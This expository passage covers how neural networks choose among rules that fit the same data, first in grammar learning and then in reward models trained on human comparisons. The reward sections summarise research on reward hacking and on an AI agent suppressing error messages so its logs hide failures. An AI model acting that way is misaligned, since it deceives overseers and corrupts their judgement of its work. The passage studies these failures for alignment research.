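Abudy and colleagues argue that minimising a wrong objective only partially cannot correct it. The parity experiment shows that partial minimisation can also give bad results even when the objective is good.

Ordinary training may already simplify networks to some extent. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that an estimate of the complexity of a network's weights falls during training, even though the training objective does not include that estimate. The estimate can rise again when the network begins to overfit.

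*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) offers another way to measure length without a penalty. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes each new batch of data using the current network, and both then train on that batch. The receiver ends up with the data and the trained network without being sent any weights. The paper proves that the extra bits this takes, called the prequential regret, set an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

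That length depends on which weights the training procedure tends to produce. Weights that it frequently produces count as short, even if writing them as fractions would take millions of bits. The measure can therefore show how much a network has compressed its data, but it can't correct the procedure's choice because it doesn't rank networks independently of the procedure.

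## What do language models show about the need for a built-in criterion?

The best-known test of whether children need built-in help in choosing a grammar is the English yes-no question. Speakers turn "The dog is barking" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. Two rules describe what they do:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

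Most sentences fit both rules. In "The dog is chasing a cat that is hissing", the first auxiliary also belongs to the main clause, so both rules give "Is the dog chasing a cat that is hissing?" The rules give different questions only when a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main one. The hierarchical rule turns "The dog that is barking has eaten" into "Has the dog that is barking eaten?", while the linear rule turns it into "Is the dog that barking has eaten?"

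Children consistently use the hierarchical rule from about age four and a half, according to a study cited in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). In what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish between the rules, so they must have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure. By one estimate, such sentences make up under 0.1% of what adults say to children, though a child who hears a million sentences could still hear hundreds of them. Researchers can remove all of these sentences from a neural network's training data.

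### Training on ambiguous questions

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions, using only questions that fit both rules. The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, including ones like "The dog that is barking has eaten", but the training never included the question forms of such sentences. McCoy and colleagues then had the networks produce those questions and checked which auxiliary came first.

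The answer depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. The researchers tested three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time, each with one of two kinds of attention (a way of looking back at earlier words) or none. They trained 100 networks of each design. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention based on position had a median accuracy of 78%, judged by the hierarchical rule. An LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, scored 5% with the same attention. Keeping the LSTM's memory within fixed bounds raised this to 43%, perhaps because an unbounded memory makes it easier to count words and track their positions. In another design, accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples.

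A second task showed that the networks that had followed the hierarchical rule did not favor hierarchy in general. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra" and not with the nearer noun, "yaks". Every design that read words in sequence almost always made the verb agree with the nearer noun.

Only one design preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. Its computations followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree, which McCoy and colleagues supplied. When they instead supplied trees that always branched to the right, the scores fell to 5% and 7%. The tree-based network could still learn the linear rule from examples that required it, so its structure gave it a preference without restricting what it could learn. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like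 generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture. Petty and Frank then found in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers also strongly preferred linear rules.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) soon overturned this conclusion. They found that previous researchers had stopped training too early, when accuracy levelled off on new sentences of the familiar types. At that point, the transformers that Murty and colleagues trained averaged below 40% on the questions that separate the rules. After 300,000 training steps, average accuracy rose to around 80%. In least-squares regression, early stopping acts much like a simplicity penalty, but here it left many networks with the wrong rule.

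Long training worked best for transformers of intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. Weight size didn't explain which depths succeeded, so a preference for small norms is unlikely to be the reason. A better predictor was how closely a network's internal computations resembled a tree.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) then varied what the networks had to predict. A language model predicts every word of the statement and the question, while a sequence-to-sequence model receives the statement and predicts only the question. For one pair of sentences, the language model made 21 predictions and the sequence-to-sequence model made ten, counting punctuation and a task marker. Of five training objectives, only language modelling gave consistently high accuracy on all five tasks, averaging about 75% on English questions.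 A GRU trained as a language model also followed the hierarchical rule, while one trained as a sequence-to-sequence model did not.

Both objectives measure only fit, and neither explicitly rewards hierarchy or simplicity. They favour different question rules because they require the network to fit different text. However, one objective that involved predicting only the question matched language modelling on German questions and passive sentences when the network read the statement strictly from left to right.

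Ahuja and colleagues also found that a single network could contain both rules. After 15,000 training steps, one transformer followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off others left one that always followed the linear rule. The researchers could still find both kinds of smaller network through most of the remaining training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find one that followed the linear rule.

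The rule that networks learned for forming questions depended heavily on the statements they had to copy. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed the statements with a clause between the subject and its verb. All 50 of their transformers then failed to learn the hierarchical rule, though the questions in the training data were the same. When every copied statement had such a clause, the transformers strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When 10% of the statements were simpler, the networks that settled on a rule scored close to either 0% or 100%, depending on the random seed.

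So the training data was ambiguous about questions but contained plenty of evidence about sentence structure. This supports the argument that children learn from indirect evidence. But a learner still has to apply to questions what it learns from statements, and networks do not always do this. When McCoy and colleagues gave a GRU clear evidence for hierarchy in the tense task, its accuracy on questions rose only from 1% to 9%.

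A less specific change to the architecture can also help. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases because the last phrase to open is the first to close. Their best transformer for this task produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time, while earlier networks typically scored 0%. On tense, however, it still favored the linear rule.

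### Is the hierarchical rule simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language models choose the hierarchical rule because it gives a simpler account of whole sentences. To test this, they used a task in which the verb must agree with its subject. They wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear one, both of which fitted the training data. They also included a plain list of the training patterns and a grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other.

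They scored the grammars as a Bayesian learner would, using a prior probability that fell with the number of symbols and rules in the grammar. Converted to description lengths in natural-log units (about 1.44 bits each), the scores for 120 sentence patterns were:

| Grammar | Length of grammar | Length of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | 1,006 |
| Linear | 619 | 616 | 1,235 |
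| List of patterns | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 |
| Any order | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 |

The hierarchical grammar has the lowest total because it describes a noun phrase once and reuses it, so it needs 38 rules, compared with 63 for the linear grammar. A transformer trained on sentences with these 120 patterns chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. For sentences with only 12 patterns, the "any order" grammar had the lowest total, and a transformer trained on them chose the correct verb about half the time.

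Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a correlation, and it is a weak one, based on only two datasets. On the smaller dataset, the hierarchical grammar still scored 17 units better than the linear grammar, or odds of more than a million to one in its favor. A Bayesian learner choosing between only these two grammars would have been nearly certain of the hierarchical one, but the transformer showed no preference.

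The totals also depend on counting each pattern once. The transformer saw 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each pattern. The linear grammar saves 23 units every time the data go through all 120 patterns, so it would make up for its extra length by about the eleventh pass. After 417 passes, the plain list would have the lowest total. Rasin and colleagues had the same problem with their list of English words. Counting patterns once is reasonable for studying grammar separately from word frequency, but it is part of the criterion, and there is no obvious reason for gradient descent to count this way.

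### What the two sides claim

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi argued that language models learn grammar by predicting text, though nobody gives them grammatical principles and their architecture hardly restricts what they can learn. He regarded this as a victory for statistical theories of learning over the view that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. He acknowledged that the models were trained on far more language than any child hears.

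Roni Katzir replied the same year that such models are poor theories of human language. He objected that they don't distinguish what is grammatical from what is likely. English speakers often say sentences like "the keys to the cabinet is missing", but on reflection they know they are wrong. A model that predicts text well should give such mistakes some probability, but that probability doesn't show that they are mistakes. Katzir also argued that the models lack people's biases toward some kinds of grammar over others.

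In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that language models do not replace linguistic theory but can show what a learner is able to acquire from experience. In their view, the models support theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and people learn it through use.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that models can learn grammar, that they can learn it from only as much language as a child hears, and that they learn it as children do. Few people now dispute that models can produce grammatical text. This counts against the view that only a learner with inborn grammar could do so, but Chomsky's 1965 requirement was that *children* have some way of choosing among grammars that fit what they hear. A model is evidence about that requirement only if its data and choices resemble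 a child's.

### Learning from as much as a child hears

Yang and colleagues report estimates that children hear between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. Language models typically train on billions. A model trained on ten billion words has 200 times as much input as a child who hears 50 million.

To make a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech. They tested yes-no questions and three other patterns that linguists use in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. One is that English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing. Each test compared a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one.

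The neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words. This is evidence against the claim that children could not learn such patterns without inborn syntax, but a model could do better than chance by choosing correctly only 55% of the time. The models also improved more slowly than children as they received more language, though Yang and colleagues caution that studies of children used different tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

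They then added three biases, two specific to language and one general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four patterns, for which evidence is scarce.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir found a similar weakness in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024). They looked at sentences in which one question word fills two gaps, such as "I know what Mary bought yesterday and sold today". Putting a noun phrase in only the second gap, as in "I know what Mary bought yesterday and sold the car today", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn these patterns adequately. One network improved considerably when the researchers added artificial examples to the training data.

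They tentatively concluded that the input was too poor and that children must therefore bring something more. The improvement makes it less likely that the network was unable to represent the pattern, but it doesn't show whether children rely on inborn grammar, a general preference for short descriptions, or information missing from text, such as intonation and the situation in which people speak.

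*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn a general preference for hierarchical grammar that they can carry over to another language. The researchers first trained small GPT-2 models on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language. For some models, half of this text consisted of sentences that supported hierarchical rules. For others, the researchers removed such sentences. They then trained all the models on English text without such sentences.

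When the first language was also English, the evidence raised accuracy on pairs of English sentences testing verb agreement from 56.0% to 61.5% (guessing would give 50%). The gain was 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Transfer failed even from English to English when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the words different codes in the two stages, so it seems to have depended on shared vocabulary. Chomsky's metric was supposed to apply to any human language, and these models did not learn anything that general.

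### Languages people supposedly cannot learn

If language models learn every pattern equally well, they lack whatever makes people learn some kinds of language and not others. Andrea Moro and colleagues claimed in 2023 that models learn "impossible" grammars as well as human ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. They shuffled the words in some versions and reversed them in others. In another, called WordHop, a marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after it. No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words this way.

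The models had more trouble with these languages than with English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found the same ranking of the shuffled languages with a tenth as much text. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also reports that models learn natural and impossible languages differently.

Some of the differences are weak evidence about bias. Five different words have 120 possible orders, so shuffling them at random adds about 6.9 bits that no learner could predict. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the hardest language in Kallini and colleagues' experiments was a random shuffle, and models learned several others almost as easily as English.

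WordHop avoids that problem because its rule is regular. Kallini and colleagues compared it with a version of English that puts the marker directly after the verb. But as Hunter (2024) points out in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, this doesn't test counting against phrase structure. A learner can put a marker next to a verb without knowing about phrases, and the models may have found the shorter distance easier. A better comparison would put the marker at the end of a phrase about four words long.

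The results also vary between languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied Kallini and colleagues' method to a range of languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. Models often learned an impossible version of a language more easily than the original.

Kallini and colleagues refuted the claim that models learn all impossible languages as well as English, but this does not show that models share human limits. Their method measures how easily a model learns a pattern that its data clearly contain, while the question experiments measure which of two rules a model chooses when both fit the data. A learner could manage to count four words when it has to and still never choose a counting rule if another rule fits.

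### Turning a prior into starting weights

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths built an explicit preference into a neural network. They drew many artificial languages from a prior that gives more probability to languages with simpler descriptions. For each language, a network started from a shared set of weights, trained on a few examples and then predicted others. They adjusted the shared starting weights so that this brief training would lead to better predictions on later languages.

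Afterwards the network learned new languages by ordinary gradient descent, with no reference to the prior. Like a Bayesian learner, it learned artificial languages from few examples. It could train on millions of words of speech to children, which would be impractical for most Bayesian learners. On English, it did slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights.

The two-weight model shows how starting weights can take the place of a criterion. Gradient descent from (3, 0) ended at the nearest weights that fit the data, and a Bayesian learner whose prior is a symmetrical bell curve centred on (3, 0) would choose the same ones. In large networks the two methods match only approximately, and researchers have to check the match by experiment.

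McCoy and Griffiths still had to write down a prior to find their starting weights. But a child might be born with something like those weights without anyone having written down a prior. The child would then prefer some grammars to others from birth without having any measure that ranks them. This would fit the argument in Jeffrey Elman and colleagues' book *Rethinking Innateness* that inborn biases lie in how the brain's neurons are connected and not in symbolic rules. McCoy, Frank and Linzen set out to test that argument in 2020.

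## What do human comparisons leave open about a reward?

Developers training a reward model face the same problem as a child learning to form questions, because many reward functions fit the comparisons people have made. More comparisons sometimes settle the choice, but in other cases several reward functions would fit even unlimited data of the same kind equally well. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, because developers don't need to choose between two reward functions that lead a chatbot to write the same replies.

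### Constants, order and scale

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people choose one reply over another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. A reward model that scores two replies 4 and 1 predicts that people will choose the first 95% of the time, and so does one that scores them 104 and 101. If people only compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own added constant, which can't be determined from the comparisons. The constant doesn't change which reply to a prompt scores highest, so it matters only if someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every reply that scores below 3.

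Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied a more general case, in which an agent takes a series of steps and earns a reward for each. They worked out which changes to the reward function would not change the data, even if the supply were unlimited. They then asked whether those changes could alter the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions.

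One such change moves reward from one step to another. Rewards of 0 for the first step of a game and 10 for the second have the same total as rewards of 5 for each, so comparisons of complete games cannot show which is correct. More generally, we can assign a number Φ(s) to every situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a complete episode, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. This change, known as potential shaping, never affects which policy is best.

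Skalse and colleagues proved the following for one fixed environment. A clip is any part of an episode, and "noisy" means that people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

| Data | What stays open | Do the data settle the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
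| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which ones are zero | Not always |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete episodes | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete episodes, plus the scale | Yes |

Mistakes make comparisons more informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, since it then averages 0.5, but not if the prize is 9. A person who never makes a mistake ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model will sometimes choose the safe outcome over the prize, about once in 60,000 comparisons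 if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. With enough data, we can infer the size of the prize from the error rate.

This method is impractical because it takes tens of thousands of comparisons of the same two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people made mistakes equally often whatever the stakes, we couldn't use their mistakes to infer how much more they value one outcome than the other. It would be much easier to ask people directly whether they prefer the gamble to the safe option.

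For a chatbot, the order of the scores is enough to determine which reply to a prompt is best, but their scale can still affect what training achieves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them very similar scores. A small language model trained on those scores did worse than models trained with less accurate reward models.

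An unknown constant can be much more damaging when an agent decides how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to go straight there. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the robot gains 1 point a step and should avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues point out that if both clips in every comparison have the same number of steps, the two reward functions predict identical choices. This is consistent with the first row of the table because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, which would reveal the constant. The problem disappears for a chatbot that writes a single reply to each prompt, since every episode then has one step.

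These guarantees apply to the environment in which people made the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues note that if an agent later reaches very different situations, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

### Accuracy or length?

The same thing can happen with ordinary replies if two qualities always vary together in the comparisons. Suppose that in every comparison one reply is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and labellers choose it about 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that reply's reward must be 3 higher than the other's. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, any two non-negative weights that sum to 3 fit the data equally well.

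Now take a new reply that is one unit more accurate than its rival but two units shorter:

| Weights (accuracy, length) | New reply's lead over its rival | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | 18% |
| (0, 3) | −6 | 0.2% |

The new reply scores higher only if the weight on accuracy is above 2. Of all the weights that fit, (1.5, 1.5) have the smallest norm, so gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty would both produce them. So a common default gives the less accurate reply the higher score, even if the labellers cared only about accuracy.

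More comparisons of the same kind would improve the estimate of the sum of the two weights, to within about 0.3 after 1,000 comparisons and about 0.03 after 100,000, but they would never determine how that sum is divided. A few comparisons between a shorter, more accurate reply and a longer, less accurate one would be far more useful. If labellers chose the shorter reply five times in a row, the odds in favour of (3, 0) over (1.5, 1.5) would rise by a factor of about 3,900.

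Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar failures in simulated robots. They computed the preferences from a known true reward instead of asking people, which let them check what each reward model had missed. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. Tien and colleagues then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

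| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon nears the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon there.

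On all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so poor training does not explain these results. In the feeding task, they scored 277 and 124 on the learned reward, but −27 and 129 on the true reward. The test comparisons couldn't reveal the problem because they came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training comparisons.

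Some of these errors came from irrelevant information. The reaching robot learned to spin its arm, partly because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing the arm's speeds and joint angles from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance. This didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant feature.

### What are people judging?

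To infer a reward from a choice, a learner needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they compare the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)],

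where V is the most reward that the agent can still earn from a given point.

Suppose again that a robot starts ten steps from a goal and loses 1 point for each step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who judges by total reward should have no preference. The first clip ends eight steps from the goal and has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The second ends twelve steps away and has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. A person who judges by regret should choose the first clip 98% of the time.

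Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes do not. For example, the unknown constant is not a problem when comparisons are based on regret, because a constant large enough to make the robot avoid its goal would also change which steps count as mistakes.

Knox and colleagues then tested both assumptions on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. The regret model predicted these choices modestly better, giving them an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing (geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses). With plenty of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but with fewer comparisons the regret model did so more often. The regret model assumes that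 people can recognise good decisions, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed a poor understanding of the task.

Whether people judge by total reward or by regret matters less for a chatbot. The two assumptions predict the same choices when both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task, as long as actions have predictable results. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main method of training language models on human feedback can be derived from either assumption. The choice becomes important when people judge excerpts from a longer task.

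Both assumptions require that people can see what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what follows when people can't. In their main example, an AI agent is supposed to install some software, and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried it or failed and hid the errors.

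Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A person who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt will value it at −3, and should prefer it to a visible error 88% of the time, even though a hidden failure is worse. The silent log looks worse only to someone who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%. A reward model trained on the first person's choices will reward hiding errors.

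Lang and colleagues proved that if a learner wrongly assumes that people see everything, unlimited comparisons will lead it to the policy that looks best to them. When each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of two things, compared with a policy that is best. In "deceptive inflation", the agent looks better because people overestimate its work by more. In "overjustification", it gives up real value to stop people underestimating its work, for instance by producing a long log that nobody wants to read, just to prove that an installation succeeded.

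The reward model may also lack information that people have. When Tien and colleagues removed the food's position from the input to the feeding robot's reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than control of the robot.

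### Small errors, large losses

Developers usually test a reward model on data similar to its training data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues argued in 2024 that low error on such data does not guarantee low regret after a policy is optimised against the model. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula that shows when a low error is enough. The gap between a policy's average score from the reward model and its average true reward is at most

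C × √(mean squared error),

where the error is an average over the replies used to train the reward model. C measures how far the policy has moved from those replies. To calculate it, we divide the probability that the policy writes each reply by the reply's probability in the training data, square these ratios, average them over the training data and take the square root. If the policy writes the same mix of replies as the training data, C is 1.

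Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one kind of reply makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training data. The reward model gives these replies a score of 1 when their true reward is 0, and scores everything else correctly. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, with a square root of 0.01. A chatbot trained to maximise the score may write only replies of this kind. C is 100 for this chatbot, so the formula allows a gap of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The actual gap is also 1, because the chatbot's replies score 1 and have a true reward of 0.

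If C is fixed, a low enough error guarantees a small gap. But optimisation can raise C, and for any error above zero, this can make the guarantee worthless. If the policy writes replies that could never have appeared in the training data, C is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. Developers also cannot measure the error in the formula from held-out comparisons, because it is the distance from the true reward, and comparisons show only which reply people chose.

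Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that a cleverer way of using the scores cannot always avoid this problem. Suppose the original language model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the best reply, and the reward model again has a mean squared error of 0.0001. Then for any method of choosing replies, some combination of true reward and reward model gives a regret of at least 0.25. This worst-case result doesn't show how often such combinations occur.

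They also analysed best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N replies and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, the replies are more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. In the example with the overrated kind of reply, the chance of drawing at least one such reply is 1% for N = 100, 63% for N = 10,000 and more than 99.99% for N = 100,000. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of N. In an experiment with mathematics word problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

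Optimisation can also do harm without finding a rare error. Suppose the true weights on accuracy and length are (3, 0), but the reward model has learned (1.5, 1.5). Each reply can use six units of effort, and a unit of accuracy takes two while a unit of length takes one. Training that follows the steepest increase in score raises accuracy and length together until both reach 2 and the effort is used up. By then the true reward has risen from 0 to 6. The score can still rise if the chatbot gives up accuracy for length, since each unit of accuracy given up frees enough effort for two units of length. Training ends with an accuracy of 0 and a length of 6. The score has then risen from 6 to 9, and the true reward has fallen back to 0.

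*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains such reversals geometrically. The possible policies form a region with flat sides, and the learned and true rewards are directions in that region. Moving in the learned direction can raise the true reward at first but later stop raising it, so harder optimisation makes the problem more likely.

### What can more comparisons repair?

New comparisons are most useful when they include replies that the trained chatbot now writes. Suppose developers add its overrated replies until they make up half of the training data. C then falls from 100 to about 1.4, so the same average error would allow a gap of only 0.014. But this applies only to the chatbot that wrote those replies. Further training may lead it to another kind of reply that the reward model overrates, and people would then have to judge its replies again.

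Even a large and varied set of comparisons may not be enough if the reward model cannot easily represent the right reward. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, larger reward models and perfectly consistent preferences, and removed irrelevant information, but the robot still failed. Its performance improved greatly only when they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, which the model could in principle have computed from its existing inputs.

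More comparisons also cannot correct a false assumption about what people see. They only give the learner a more precise estimate of which logs people like. Lang and colleagues therefore asked what a learner could infer if it had an exact model of what people believe when they read each log. In the example of the long log, unlimited comparisons would then determine the value of every complete episode, apart from a constant. Small errors in that model would cause only small errors in these values.

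In the example of the hidden errors, however, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose success is really worth 6 without suppression and 5 with it, and people who see a successful log think the two cases are equally likely. They will value the log at 5.5. Values of 1 without suppression and 10 with it have the same average, so they predict the same choices, but they would reward the agent for suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can choose correctly between such reward functions without further assumptions or an inductive bias.

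Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated people, using two sets of beliefs for each. A learner that ignored the limits on what people saw never found the best policy. A learner that modelled people's beliefs correctly found it in three of the four cases, though they attribute one success to luck, because the comparisons had left the reward ambiguous. Outside a simulation, a developer would also have to find out what people believe, which may differ from person to person.

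Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements of partial information, which are easy to collect, with some judgements of the full facts, which are harder to collect. If people could see whether the agent had suppressed errors, they could compare the two kinds of successful installation directly. If the values were 6 without suppression and 5 with it, we would expect people to prefer the installation without suppression 73% of the time, but if the values were 1 and 10, only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

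## What picks the reward model by default?

To make a reward model, developers usually take a base model, which has already learned to predict text, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. Training then adjusts the weights until the scores fit the recorded comparisons. The usual objective measures only this fit, so something else determines which of the reward functions that fit the data training produces.

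The starting weights are one influence on the result, as in the two-weight model. A reward model starts with billions of weights that pretraining has already shaped, and much of what they encode can remain after reward training.

### Inherited values

In a 2025 study, Brian Christian and colleagues gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every item in their vocabularies as an answer. One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

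In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically on ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world, in various phrasings, and half for the worst. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

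Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "best" prompts than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "worst" prompts, both differences reversed. The effects were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank drawn from the favoured group would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

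A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, but for both "best" and "worst" prompts. They may favour those words whatever the prompt.

The ten reward models also differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the underlying language models. The pretrained versions of a 2-billion-weight Gemma and a 3-billion-weight Llama already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words.

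They then compared larger versions by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward is

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The second factor is positive for words that Llama favours, and the first keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would use. For example, a word with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 scores 0.63, while a word with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ scores almost zero despite its larger ratio. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with size. A difference in size is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

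The most informative experiment trained new reward models from the small Llama and the small Gemma, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The gap stabilised without closing about a third of the way through training, after roughly 51,000 comparisons.

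More data helped, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Even then, the gap did not close for reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its biases too.

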